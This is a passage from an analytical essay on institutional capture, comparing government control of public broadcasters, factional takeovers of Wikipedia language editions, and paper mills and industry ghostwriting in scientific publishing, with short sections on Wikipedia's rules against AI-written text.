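Reach seems to matter more than credibility to a government that already controls a broadcaster. Orbán's government held on to M1 for more than a decade, even though propaganda destroyed public trust in it, and made it more strident after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. M1 still reached rural viewers who had few alternatives. In Italy, too, channels continued to influence votes even though people knew who controlled them. Credibility may still have mattered when the government took over the broadcaster,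 because the broadcaster had more of it then.

Weak defences explain the timing of these interventions better than credibility or reach does. Broadcasters rarely become more trusted or more widely watched in the weeks after an election, but elections gave governments in Poland, Slovakia and Hungary the votes to act. Reach gives nearly every government some motive to interfere, but when it can do so depends largely on its majority. The American case needs a different explanation, because Congress gained no influence over PBS or NPR by defunding them. The aim seems to have been to stop paying for coverage that the governing party disliked and could not control. Independence can therefore protect a broadcaster from takeover while making it more likely to lose its funding.

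These cases cannot show how often trust or good law deters a government from trying to capture a broadcaster. Jasin chose five countries because the Monitor had changed its rating of their media, and journalists seldom report on a government that could have captured a broadcaster but left it alone. Law, public opinion or their own principles may have restrained governments in Norway and Switzerland, and their inaction would look the same whatever the reason.

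## Wikipedia: why some editions held and one was taken over

A parliament cannot dismiss Wikipedia's editors, but a group of editors that outvotes or outlasts the others can change the rules, much as a parliamentary majority can rewrite a broadcasting law. The language editions share software and core rules, so researchers can compare editions that resisted takeover with one that did not.

### How editors keep control of the text

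Much of Wikipedia's protection comes from its rules on sources, which let editors remove any claim that lacks a reliable source. Editors of the English edition also grade sources, from generally reliable down to "deprecated", meaning articles should almost never cite them. An attacker often needs a respectable publication to have already printed a falsehood for it to last on Wikipedia.

Editors who disagree with a change can revert it, which restores the earlier version until there is a consensus for the new one. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, puts the usual threshold for consensus at two-thirds of the votes, from voters who show that they know the rules. Requiring consensus helps whoever is defending the existing text, whether it is accurate or slanted.

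Automated programs called bots revert obvious vandalism, often within seconds. The English edition has about 1,000 elected administrators. Candidates need at least 500 edits to stand and usually about 75% support to win. An Arbitration Committee of 13 to 18 members rules on the worst disputes, mainly on how people behaved and seldom on what an article should contain. Editors elect the committee by secret ballot each year.

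Anyone can see the edit histories, but a few trusted users called checkusers can also see accounts' internet addresses. This helps them expose sockpuppets, the extra accounts that one person runs to look like several people.

### How English Wikipedia stopped giving both sides

Steinsson chose 63 articles on subjects that public debate had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and coded the opening section of each as it stood at the end of every year from 2001 to 2020. The scale had five steps:

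1. The article treats the fringe view as normal and includes no criticism.
2. It presents a live dispute between two sides.
3. It gives the critics more weight but lets supporters reply.
4. It reports an overwhelming consensus against the view but leaves supporters some room.
5. It states as fact that the view is wrong and explains why.

The articles moved towards the fifth step over time, and none moved the other way. The early article on homeopathy set out what advocates and critics said. By 2020, its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific.

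The scale measures how firmly an article rejects a view that Steinsson had already classed as fringe, so it measures accuracy only where that label is right. The label is clearly right for homeopathy, but people could reasonably disagree about it for some political subjects.

Steinsson read discussion pages, arbitration rulings and the records of individual editors to find out why the articles changed. The neutrality rule requires articles to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion, but editors disagreed about what that meant. Some wanted to describe each side and leave readers to judge, while others wanted to state as fact what the best sources agreed on.

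The second camp won some important early disputes. The Arbitration Committee ruled on climate change in 2005 and on pseudoscience in 2006, and most of the prolific editors it punished belonged to the camp more sympathetic to fringe views. Between 2005 and 2008, fairly small groups of experienced editors wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical claims, which gave the winners more rules to cite.

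Some of the losers kept fighting the consensus until administrators banned them. Others adapted to the stricter reading, and many got discouraged and left. Each departure made their side more likely to lose the next dispute. The winners had more experience with the rules and could share the work of reverting edits. An outnumbered editor had to revert alone and risked punishment for doing it too often.

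The result of a vote can change because editors leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a ban on a source needs two-thirds support, and 60 editors favor it while 40 object. The ban fails. Over the next few years, 15 of the objectors and five of the supporters leave. The same proposal would then get 55 votes to 25, or 69%, and pass. Steinsson thinks this is roughly what happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that editors voted to deprecate in 2017. Earlier attempts to ban such sources had failed, but many of the editors who blocked them had since left. Editors deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

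To check that this was happening across the encyclopedia, Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes and looked up what became of the voters. Those on the fringe-sympathetic side had left, cut back their editing or been banned more often than those on the other side. The evidence also counts against some other explanations. Donald Trump's election in 2016 cannot have caused a change that began a decade earlier, and most long-serving editors on both sides kept voting as they always had.

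A review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), points out that Steinsson published the coding of the articles but not the classification of individual editors, so outsiders cannot check who belonged to which camp. Steinsson also says that the raw numbers understate the effect, because many of the fringe-sympathetic editors who left were unusually active. That may be true, but it makes the case depend partly on Steinsson's judgement of which editors mattered. The explanation for the well-documented change in the articles is therefore plausible but harder to verify than the change itself.

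### Why the Croatian edition fell and the Serbian one did not

Croatian and Serbian speakers can understand each other, and Wikipedia also has Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022. Five worked across many language editions, five edited the Croatian one, four edited the Serbian one and one edited mainly in English. Without a fixed hypothesis, the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes and arrived at three conditions that together made takeover possible.

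The first was high value as a target, and both the Croatian and Serbian editions had it. The figures below are monthly averages since 2016, except for the number of articles.

| Edition | Reader devices | Active editors | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Croatian** | 4 million | 181 | 213,000 |
| **Serbian** | 4 million | 318 | 662,000 |
| **Serbo-Croatian** | 2 million | 40 | 457,000 |
| **Bosnian** | 1 million | 44 | 90,000 |

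The Serbo-Croatian edition had little to offer nationalists, and one interviewee described it as a place for "outcasts". It and the Bosnian edition had less than a quarter as many active editors as the Croatian one, yet no faction took over either. A small community seems to be fairly safe if few people want to control it.

The second condition was a closed leadership. By contrast, a founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a "bureaucrat", who could appoint and remove administrators. A patient attacker could have qualified within weeks, but it was hard for one faction to control appointments because everyone else could qualify just as quickly.

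On Croatian Wikipedia, the founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and one of their successors became practically the only active bureaucrat. Another administrator built a personal following and moved discussions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to an interviewee who had worked on several misconduct cases, this person installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated account data. Checkusers have the tools to expose sockpuppets, which this group was using.

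The third condition was personal rule instead of written rules. The Serbian edition had a procedure for removing administrators, and only accounts that were at least three months old and recently active could vote in administrator elections. The Croatian edition's page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, and the edition had no agreed policy on when to block someone. Its ruling group used sockpuppets to rig elections. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Serbian Wikipedia also had the support of Wikimedia Serbia, a local non-profit whose public work drew outside attention to the project and made an attempted takeover harder to hide.

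The group used its power to bias the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. English Wikipedia's editors had stopped giving both sides equal weight on homeopathy. Their stricter reading of neutrality would have ruled out the same treatment of Jasenovac, so it made this kind of bias harder to introduce.

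The Serbian edition had both open leadership and written rules, while the Croatian edition had neither, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered more. Kharazian and colleagues suggest, as an inference from their model, that an edition with only one would face a medium risk. Much of the evidence for early openness comes from a Serbian founder's recollections after the outcome was known. Serbian also has about 7.3 million native speakers to Croatian's 4.9 million, which gives the Serbian edition more potential editors. But the takeover probably caused some of the gap in active editors, since several interviewees said that people had stopped editing Croatian Wikipedia because it was so hostile.

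Editors have reported similar arrangements, in varying detail, on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions. Complaints about the Azerbaijani edition included abusive blocks, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and slanted articles on the Armenian genocide. Japanese Wikipedia is one of the largest editions, so a big community may not be enough protection either.

### How volunteers undid the takeover

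Several Croatian editors tried and failed to break the group's control, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The breakthrough came in 2020, when an administrator called Kubura was found to have used sockpuppets to manipulate discussions and elections. Editors from across the Wikimedia projects publicly debated a ban, and Kubura was banned globally in November 2020. New administrators could then win election.

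The group had slanted history in plain sight for years, but proof that it had cheated in votes probably made it easier for outsiders to act. A volunteer who reads no Croatian can judge whether two accounts belong to the same person, but would struggle to judge an article about the Ustaše. A faction that won its elections honestly would therefore be harder to remove.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, became involved late. It began planning its report on the affair during the debate over Kubura, and the outside expert who wrote the report started work in February 2021 (The Signpost, 2021). The expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and called the case evidence of a "significant weakness" in how the wider movement governs itself.

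Recovery has been slow. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues about writing a welcome article on Croatia's minority languages, which would have been "impossible" under the old administrators. But the edition's blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022, and a new administrator spent so much time dealing with vandalism that they had little left for writing rules.

### When exits entrench accuracy, and when they entrench bias

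In both the English and the Croatian editions, editors on the losing side left, and those who stayed faced less opposition. The English edition then moved towards mainstream scholarship, while the Croatian edition moved away from it. Exits therefore seem to strengthen whichever side wins the early disputes, whether or not that side is right, as predicted by the threshold model of 50 careful editors and 50 partisans. Steinsson sees similar processes in the US Republican Party, where critics of Trump have retired, and in authoritarian-leaning EU countries, whose unhappy citizens can move abroad.

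On the English edition, elected arbitrators heard the early disputes in public, and many other editors wanted to give priority to scientific publications, whose contents the losing side could not change. On the Croatian edition, the people accused of bias chose who would judge the accusations. This difference probably made accuracy more likely on the English edition but did not guarantee it. Steinsson says the outcome was neither inevitable nor even likely given the original design.

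Serbian Wikipedia complicates the theory because neither side drove the other out. One of its editors described the community as split "50-50" between liberals and right-wingers. Limits on administrators may have kept editors who lost one dispute from giving up before the next. Kharazian and colleagues connect this balance with a 2019 study by Feng Shi and others, which found that politically mixed groups of editors write better articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded groups. Mixed groups argue for longer, which seems to improve the articles.

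That finding suggests a possible weakness in the English edition. If argument between opponents improves articles, an edition that loses one side may be better protected against fringe claims but less able to notice its own mistakes. Serbian Wikipedia is also a counterexample to Forethought's idea that quality reinforces itself, since it suggests that a community can stay contested for many years without tipping either way.

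### What defence costs

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, traced much of the fall to the edition's own defences. They rated the first edits of a sample of newcomers and found that the share who were well-meaning and useful had hardly changed since 2006. But editors and their automated tools were rejecting more of these newcomers' work, and people whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay.

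The editors who left this way were not vandals. They might have become patrollers and administrators, so a filter that keeps out more bad edits now can leave fewer people to catch them later. Halfaker and colleagues also found that the rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. This hinders factions that want to rewrite the rules, but also editors who want to fix bad ones.

Automation at least saves labour. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on the English edition, broke down four times for days or weeks. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Stuart Geiger and Halfaker treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment, since there was no reason to think that vandals had timed their edits to match. The typical time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. Other editors and tools eventually caught the damage that the bot would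 have removed, so more readers saw vandalism but there was little sign of permanent harm. However, volunteers might not be able to cover for a bot for years, and the experiment tested only the repair of obvious damage that a bot can recognise.

The workload has grown since then. Tilman Bayer (2026) summarises a study of more than 20 million entries in the English edition's block log from 2004 to 2024, a period in which Wikipedia became more visible while participation declined. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*, by the study's author, explains that blocks have become much more frequent in recent years mainly because administrators use bots to block proxies in advance. Proxies are servers that hide where a user is connecting from. Most of these blocks therefore do not involve a person caught misbehaving, so the rising total is a poor measure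 of attacks. Blocking proxies also shuts out honest people who use them for privacy or to get round censorship.

Abuse can also deprive Wikipedia of volunteers. University of Technology Sydney's *Abuse of knowledge* describes editors leaving because of abuse from other editors, including a threat to find one of them and slit their throat. An attacker who cannot win an argument can still drive opponents away by making the work unpleasant enough.

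### Attackers since 2020

Elections show how the number of attempts changes with the stakes. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) examines US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential campaign. Edits rose sharply around major political events, as did the predicted risk that other editors would revert them. Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's, drew more edits than Democrats' pages, and those edits had a higher predicted risk of being reverted.

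Editors quickly reverted the most suspicious-looking edits, but less obvious problems could last a long time. The researchers read more than 1,700 edits and found overt misinformation in fewer than 20, or about 1%. Most of these cases involved biased wording, and few involved false facts. This fits the planted-error tests, in which small, plausible falsehoods often survived. It also suggests that *A* rises with an article's political value while *p* stays low for crude attacks. However, a high risk of reversal does not prove that an edit was an attack, because editors may also revert fair edits to bitterly contested pages.

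Commercial attackers can work over many years. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, its reporters revealed in January 2026 that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to alter its clients' pages without disclosing it, which breaks Wikipedia's terms. The clients included the state of Qatar and one of Libya's rival governments. The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage. Portland has denied the allegations.

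The Bureau stresses how hard the middlemen found it to get such edits to stick. But if its account is right, the work went on for eight years, so the firm presumably thought it was worth paying for. A campaign can be profitable even if each edit is likely to fail, because one flattering paragraph that survives on a well-read page may make up for many that are deleted. Elon Musk later endorsed a post that presented the investigation as proof of Wikipedia's corruption. He was promoting a rival, Grokipedia, which had no comparable public record of its failures.

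State-linked editing is harder to confirm. For *Wikipedia in Wartime*, Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024) interviewed experienced English editors who worked on articles about Russia's war in Ukraine. According to *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025), the interviews produced no evidence of a state-sponsored operation, though editors described disruption by accounts on both sides. Editors might not notice a skilful operation.

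The Russian fork is a copy of Wikipedia that its makers altered to comply with Russian law. Anyone who runs a copy can change its articles without persuading Wikipedia's volunteers. The fork suggests that people may resort to imitation when taking over the original is too hard.

Citations are another way to plant material. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a pilot study of four pro-Kremlin outlets with links to Russian intelligence, which found that hundreds of Wikipedia articles referred to them. Some of these references may be careless or describe the outlets as propaganda, so the total does not show how many were planted. The article also mentions the infiltration of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Foundation investigated for nearly a year.

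In 2026 the Foundation banned another group of editors, which raises doubts about Serbian Wikipedia's record. Outside media mostly described the editors as ultra-nationalists. The Signpost (2026), drawing partly on public reactions on Serbian Wikipedia, found a mixture of government supporters, government opponents and people with little political history, but it lacked the staff to investigate further. The Foundation's Croatian report had also pointed to possible far-right editing on the Serbian edition. If the bans did stop an attempted takeover, the Serbian edition's own rules were not enough, and it too needed outside help.

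A central body that can ban people from every edition is useful when local administrators are the problem, but it also gives governments and campaigners one organisation to pressure. Under the Foundation's policy, such bans are a last resort.

### The dispute over political bias

Conservative critics argue that English Wikipedia has itself come under one side's control. Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, reviewed a conservative think tank's report that measured the emotional tone of the words around political terms. The report found that articles were more likely to attach negative sentiment to terms associated with the right, a bias it called "mild to moderate". The measure covers a lot of text rather than a few chosen examples, but it cannot show whether the tone came from Wikipedia's editors, the sources they cited or the events they described.

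Other critics focus on sources. Fox News' *How Wikipedia made Trump authoritarian* objects to a *Guardian* article that quoted the political scientist Steven Levitsky without mentioning that he advises a group campaigning against authoritarianism. It also criticizes editors for creating an article called "Donald Trump and fascism" six weeks before the 2024 election. Levitsky's role does not make him wrong, but the example shows how an encyclopedia that relies on particular newspapers can inherit their choice of experts.

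Steinsson's findings give this complaint some support. The editors who stayed decided which sources counted as reliable, and Steinsson writes that the resulting articles have "the perception of a liberal bent in U.S. politics". Several editors who left complained of bias and an unbeatable clique. Larry Sanger, the co-founder who drafted the neutrality rule, has condemned how editors came to interpret it. If the winners of an institution's internal disputes can reinterpret its stated purpose, that purpose is a less independent standard for judging whether the institution has been captured.

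Other evidence counts against a steady leftward takeover. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found in 2012 that Wikipedia's coverage of US politics had been moving from left to right, mostly because newer articles leaned Republican. They later found that most individual articles kept roughly the slant they started with. These findings predate most of the bans on sources, however. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder and hardly a neutral judge, has said that he looks for examples of left-wing bias and finds it "pretty hard" to come up with any, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

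Part of the disagreement is about what neutrality requires. Sanger thinks a neutral encyclopedia should report a controversy without taking a side. Most current editors think it should give each view the weight that reliable sources give it, which means very little weight for claims that homeopathy works. The second approach works better where there is strong evidence. Political labels often lack such evidence, so the choice of sources matters much more. English Wikipedia may well be both more accurate about science than it used to be and somewhat slanted on American politics.

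A slant of that kind is much less serious than what happened on Croatian Wikipedia, where administrators rigged elections and blocked people for complaining. Firmer conclusions will need more research. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) suggests that studies of the neutrality policy are scarce partly because researchers have to understand both how Wikipedia works and its complicated idea of neutrality.

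Some critics have moved from argument to pressure. Musk told his followers to "Defund Wikipedia", and the Heritage Foundation, a right-wing think tank, reportedly planned to "identify and target" its editors, according to another article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Most editors use pseudonyms, but their entire editing histories are public. This openness helps volunteers catch sockpuppets, but the histories can also contain clues that help someone identify an editor.

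### Rules on text written by AI

Language models threaten the balance of effort that Wikipedia depends on. With one, a person can produce a long article with plausible citations in a minute, while an editor may need hours to check it. In the inspection game, this means the effort needed to lie has fallen much more than the effort needed to check.

Editors of the English edition tightened their rules on AI writing in stages. In August 2025 they let administrators skip the usual week-long discussion when deleting articles that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. Later that year they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder because it did not cover additions to existing articles.

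The broader rule followed on 20 March 2026, prohibiting the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content on the grounds that the results often violate Wikipedia's core policies. One editor told 404 Media for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that reports about AI text were by then overwhelming editors. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2 and describes two exceptions. Editors may use AI to copyedit their own writing if it adds nothing new, and to help translate articles from a language they know well enough to check the result. German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a more comprehensive ban with support from almost two-thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

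The English rule is hard to enforce. Its guidance warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. This protects honest newcomers from the kind of rejection Halfaker and colleagues described, but a careful cheat who removes the obvious signs and supplies real sources may avoid detection. Reviewers must then check whether each source supports the claim, which is slow and requires volunteers, whom English Wikipedia has found hard to keep.

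## Scientific publishing: what the records of fraud and sponsorship show

Wikipedia's rules favour peer-reviewed papers as sources, so anyone who gets a slanted paper into a journal may also influence the encyclopedia. Unlike Wikipedia, journals give contributors a publication to put on a CV, which is worth paying for.

### What a journal's name is worth

Many universities and hospitals, when judging researchers, count only papers in journals indexed by Web of Science or Scopus, two commercial databases that vet journals before listing them. They may also rank these journals by impact factor. A paper in the right journal can therefore be worth buying even if nobody reads it. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write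 papers for them, or writing papers for others.

Much of a journal's value to authors comes from being indexed. *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, published over 10,000 articles in 2024. Web of Science removed it in November 2025 over concerns about quality, and in 2026 it had published fewer than 1,000 articles by September, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Stricter editing may explain part of the fall, but many authors presumably left because the journal was no longer in Web of Science.

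### Editors who accept too many bad papers

Few journals name the editor who accepted each paper. *PLOS ONE* does, so Richardson and colleagues could check whether the same editors had accepted its retracted papers. They looked at 276,956 articles published since 2006 and the 18,329 editors who had accepted them. For each editor, they compared the number of papers later retracted with the number expected by chance, given the journal's retraction rate in each year.

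Suppose an editor accepted 100 papers in years when the journal retracted one paper in 400. The expected number of retractions is 0.25, and the probability of five or more by bad luck is about 7 in a million. Among thousands of editors, a few will look suspicious by chance, so the researchers set a threshold at which only about 5% of flagged editors should be false alarms.

This test flagged 22 editors. Another version, which used critical comments on PubPeer, a website where people discuss problems in published papers, flagged 33. The researchers also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they identified 45 suspicious editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. About 6% of the articles these editors handled were retracted, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. More than half of the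 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, spread across four countries, mostly sent their own submissions to each other.

The pattern is hard to explain without some coordination, but the retraction counts are partly circular evidence. When a journal's staff suspect an editor, they may review everything that editor accepted and retract many papers at once. The data also cannot distinguish editors paid by a paper mill from academics doing favours for friends. They exclude rejected manuscripts, so they cannot be used to calculate how often attackers succeed.

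*PLOS ONE* may also look worse than other journals because it is more open. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), Renee Hoch, its publisher's head of publication ethics, says these problems affect the whole industry. She also says PLOS now screens papers, authors and editors more thoroughly. Richardson and colleagues found similar patterns at Hindawi, which also named its editors. In the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers, they flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal.

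A paper mill can therefore use a journal without taking it over. A few cooperative editors can get its papers published even if the other editors are honest, and those papers carry the journal's name like any others.

### Shared images and changing journals

When papers by unrelated authors use the same photograph for different experiments, at least one of the papers is misleading. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of such images from PubPeer and linked every pair of papers that shared one. The network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links. They divided it into tightly connected clusters and measured how widely the papers in each cluster were spread across years and publishers.

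In nearly every cluster, the papers were much more concentrated than chance would predict. A business that produced papers from a stock of images and placed them through the same few editors would leave clusters like these, while a lone cheat who copied images from all over the literature would leave scattered links. But anyone who notices a reused image will probably check similar papers in the same journal next, which could create some of the concentration. The researchers excluded groups of fewer than 30 papers, so the analysis leaves out small operations. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers in the network.

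Brokers place papers in journals for authors or paper mills. One broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), advertised guaranteed publication in a list of journals. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of ARDA's website to show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals Scopus indexed. In May 2021, ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had recently removed, then added new ones.

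This shows that de-indexing a journal hurts a broker's trade in it, but that the broker can switch to other journals. However, ARDA is a single company, and its list is advertising, so it may have named some journals whose editors had no arrangement with it.

Seventeen of the 188 journals that ARDA listed over the years were suspected of being hijacked, meaning that a paper mill had taken complete editorial control of a once-legitimate journal. ("Hijacked" can also refer to a fake website that copies a real journal's title.) One journal on ARDA's list, about HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. In five journals that the researchers examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles were outside the stated subject. Readers would notice this at once, but a promotion committee that only checks whether a journal is indexed might not.

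### How fast fraud is growing

To estimate growth, Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products into one list of 32,786 papers. They plotted the number published each year on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line, and calculated the doubling time from the line's slope.

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
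|---|---|---|
| **Suspected paper-mill products** | 1.5 years | 59% |
| **Retracted papers** | 3.3 years | 23% |
| **Papers with PubPeer comments** | 3.6 years | 21% |
| **All papers** | 15 years | 5% |

At these rates, paper-mill output would increase tenfold in five years while the whole literature grew by about a quarter, so the mills' share would rise eightfold. That growth cannot last, because the share would soon exceed 100%. The estimate also includes only detected fraud. If investigators look harder at recent papers, or have learned to recognise only recent templates, detected fraud will grow faster than actual fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have existed.

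Scancar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by screening cancer research from every year with the same model. The share of papers the model flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to just over 15% in the early 2020s, doubling roughly every five years. The true growth was steeper if most of the early flags were mistakes. The model was trained mainly on papers published between 2013 and 2023, so it may also have missed older kinds of fraud. Fraud is probably growing much faster than science as a whole, but the 1.5-year figure should not be treated as its actual growth rate.

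### Weak journals or leading ones

Hindawi's journals were useful to paper mills because many were indexed but easy to get into. The publisher relied heavily on special issues, which are themed collections organised by guest editors. A mill's associates could gain editorial power by offering to run one. After the scandal, Wiley closed 19 of the journals and stopped using the Hindawi name. Hindawi's nearly 11,000 retractions were equivalent to about a sixth of the entries in Retraction Watch's database in June 2025.

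Hindawi stands out in retraction counts partly because Wiley decided to clean it up. The cancer screening covered every publisher, including those that had not investigated their own papers. The model flagged 67% of cancer papers from the small publisher Verduci Editore, all in one journal, and 38% of those from Spandidos. The rate was around 10% at Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, but these companies publish so much that they had the most flagged papers, with 40,293 at Springer Nature alone.

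Fraud has also become more common in leading journals. Among the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the model flagged 11.7% of cancer papers in 2022, not far below the 15% for the whole field. In tests, it missed 13% of paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of genuine ones. After correcting for those errors, the share of paper-mill papers in the leading journals is roughly 9% to 13%.

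This correction depends on the papers the researchers chose as examples of genuine research, which came from four elite journals, such as *Cell*, along with Nordic papers and highly cited Taiwanese ones. An honest but routine paper by a hospital doctor in China may look more like a mill's work than any of these do. Scancar and colleagues reply that 90% of the paper-mill products the model missed were Chinese, which would be unlikely if it were simply flagging a Chinese style of writing. But that figure doesn't show how the model treats honest Chinese papers, and only 5% of the genuine papers in its training set came from Chinese institutions. Because the study treated papers in *Cell* as genuine, it also cannot show whether mills have reached the most prestigious journals.

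Retraction rates vary by subject as well as by journal. Richardson and colleagues compared closely related areas of RNA biology, where corrections for errors were about equally common. Retractions peaked at around 4% for research on microRNAs and cancer but stayed near 0.1% for CRISPR gene editing. In the worst-affected areas, some journals retracted more than 10% of their papers and others almost none. This could reflect differences in editorial quality or in journals' willingness to investigate.

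Fraud is most concentrated in weak journals, but it is also rising in leading ones, where paper mills can charge more and so have a reason to try more often. If they do, the lower share of flagged papers in leading journals means that good editing stops a larger proportion of attempts there, even though the number that succeed is still growing.

### Paying for the answer

A company that sponsors research wants the paper in a good journal so that readers will believe its conclusion, whereas a paper mill's customer needs the publication and may not care what it concludes.

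In 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of research on Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weedkiller. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested that the company could save money on a new paper by writing it and having outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review this way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) also reports the response of Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, that the review's acknowledgements properly credited Monsanto's scientists.

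The review had 614 citations in Web of Science when the journal retracted it. Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of academic work on glyphosate. In *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025), they write that most papers citing it did not mention its origins, and that public health agencies kept citing it without caveats after 2017. Wikipedia editors who tried to add a note about the ghostwriting were overruled on the grounds that the review had passed peer review and had not been retracted. Wikipedia's safeguards against bad sources protected this one because they depended on the journal to correct its own record.

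The journal retracted the paper quickly once someone asked. Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal in July 2025, its editors investigated within a month, and the retraction notice appeared that November. Martin van den Berg, one of the two chief editors, said that nobody had complained to him before and that the journal could have acted in 2017. The journal had other links to industry. Kaurov and Oreskes cite an analysis of its papers on tobacco and nicotine from 2013 to mid-2015, which found that 96% had authors with ties to the tobacco industry and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and now refuses papers supported by tobacco companies.

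Some toxicologists think the retraction was wrong. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. He had criticised the review for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies and omitting others, but they reply that competitors owned the omitted studies and that the review disclosed the omission. They add that later assessments with access to the omitted studies reached similar conclusions, and that regulators do their own analyses rather than relying on old reviews.

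These are reasonable points about glyphosate, but they don't address authorship. Readers gave the review weight partly because they thought independent scientists had written it, and a true conclusion would not make that belief correct. The 66 signatories also include current or former employees of Dow and of consulting firms. Another signatory, Helmut Greim, is lead author of a 2015 review that the group cites in support. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher of Greim's review is investigating it and a 2013 paper over similar allegations. One of Greim's co-authors stands by the review, which openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author, and an author of the 2013 paper denies that it was ghostwritten. The critics have interests too. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking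 for these retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

The retraction doesn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer.

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods were no worse by standard checks, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

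That last finding matters for journals because reviewers looking for sloppy methods will not find the cause of the difference. A company can run a careful trial against a weak rival drug, or publish only its good results, much as the propagandist does in the model by Weatherall and colleagues. Companies may also choose to test products that are more likely to work, so bias may not explain all of the difference.

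Reviews of existing research leave more room for judgement. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews on the health effects of passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The quality of the reviews did not explain the gap.

### Papers and reviews written by AI

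Language models make it easier to produce a plausible paper. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. Most of this use is probably honest editing, often by people writing in a second language, so the estimate does not measure fraud.

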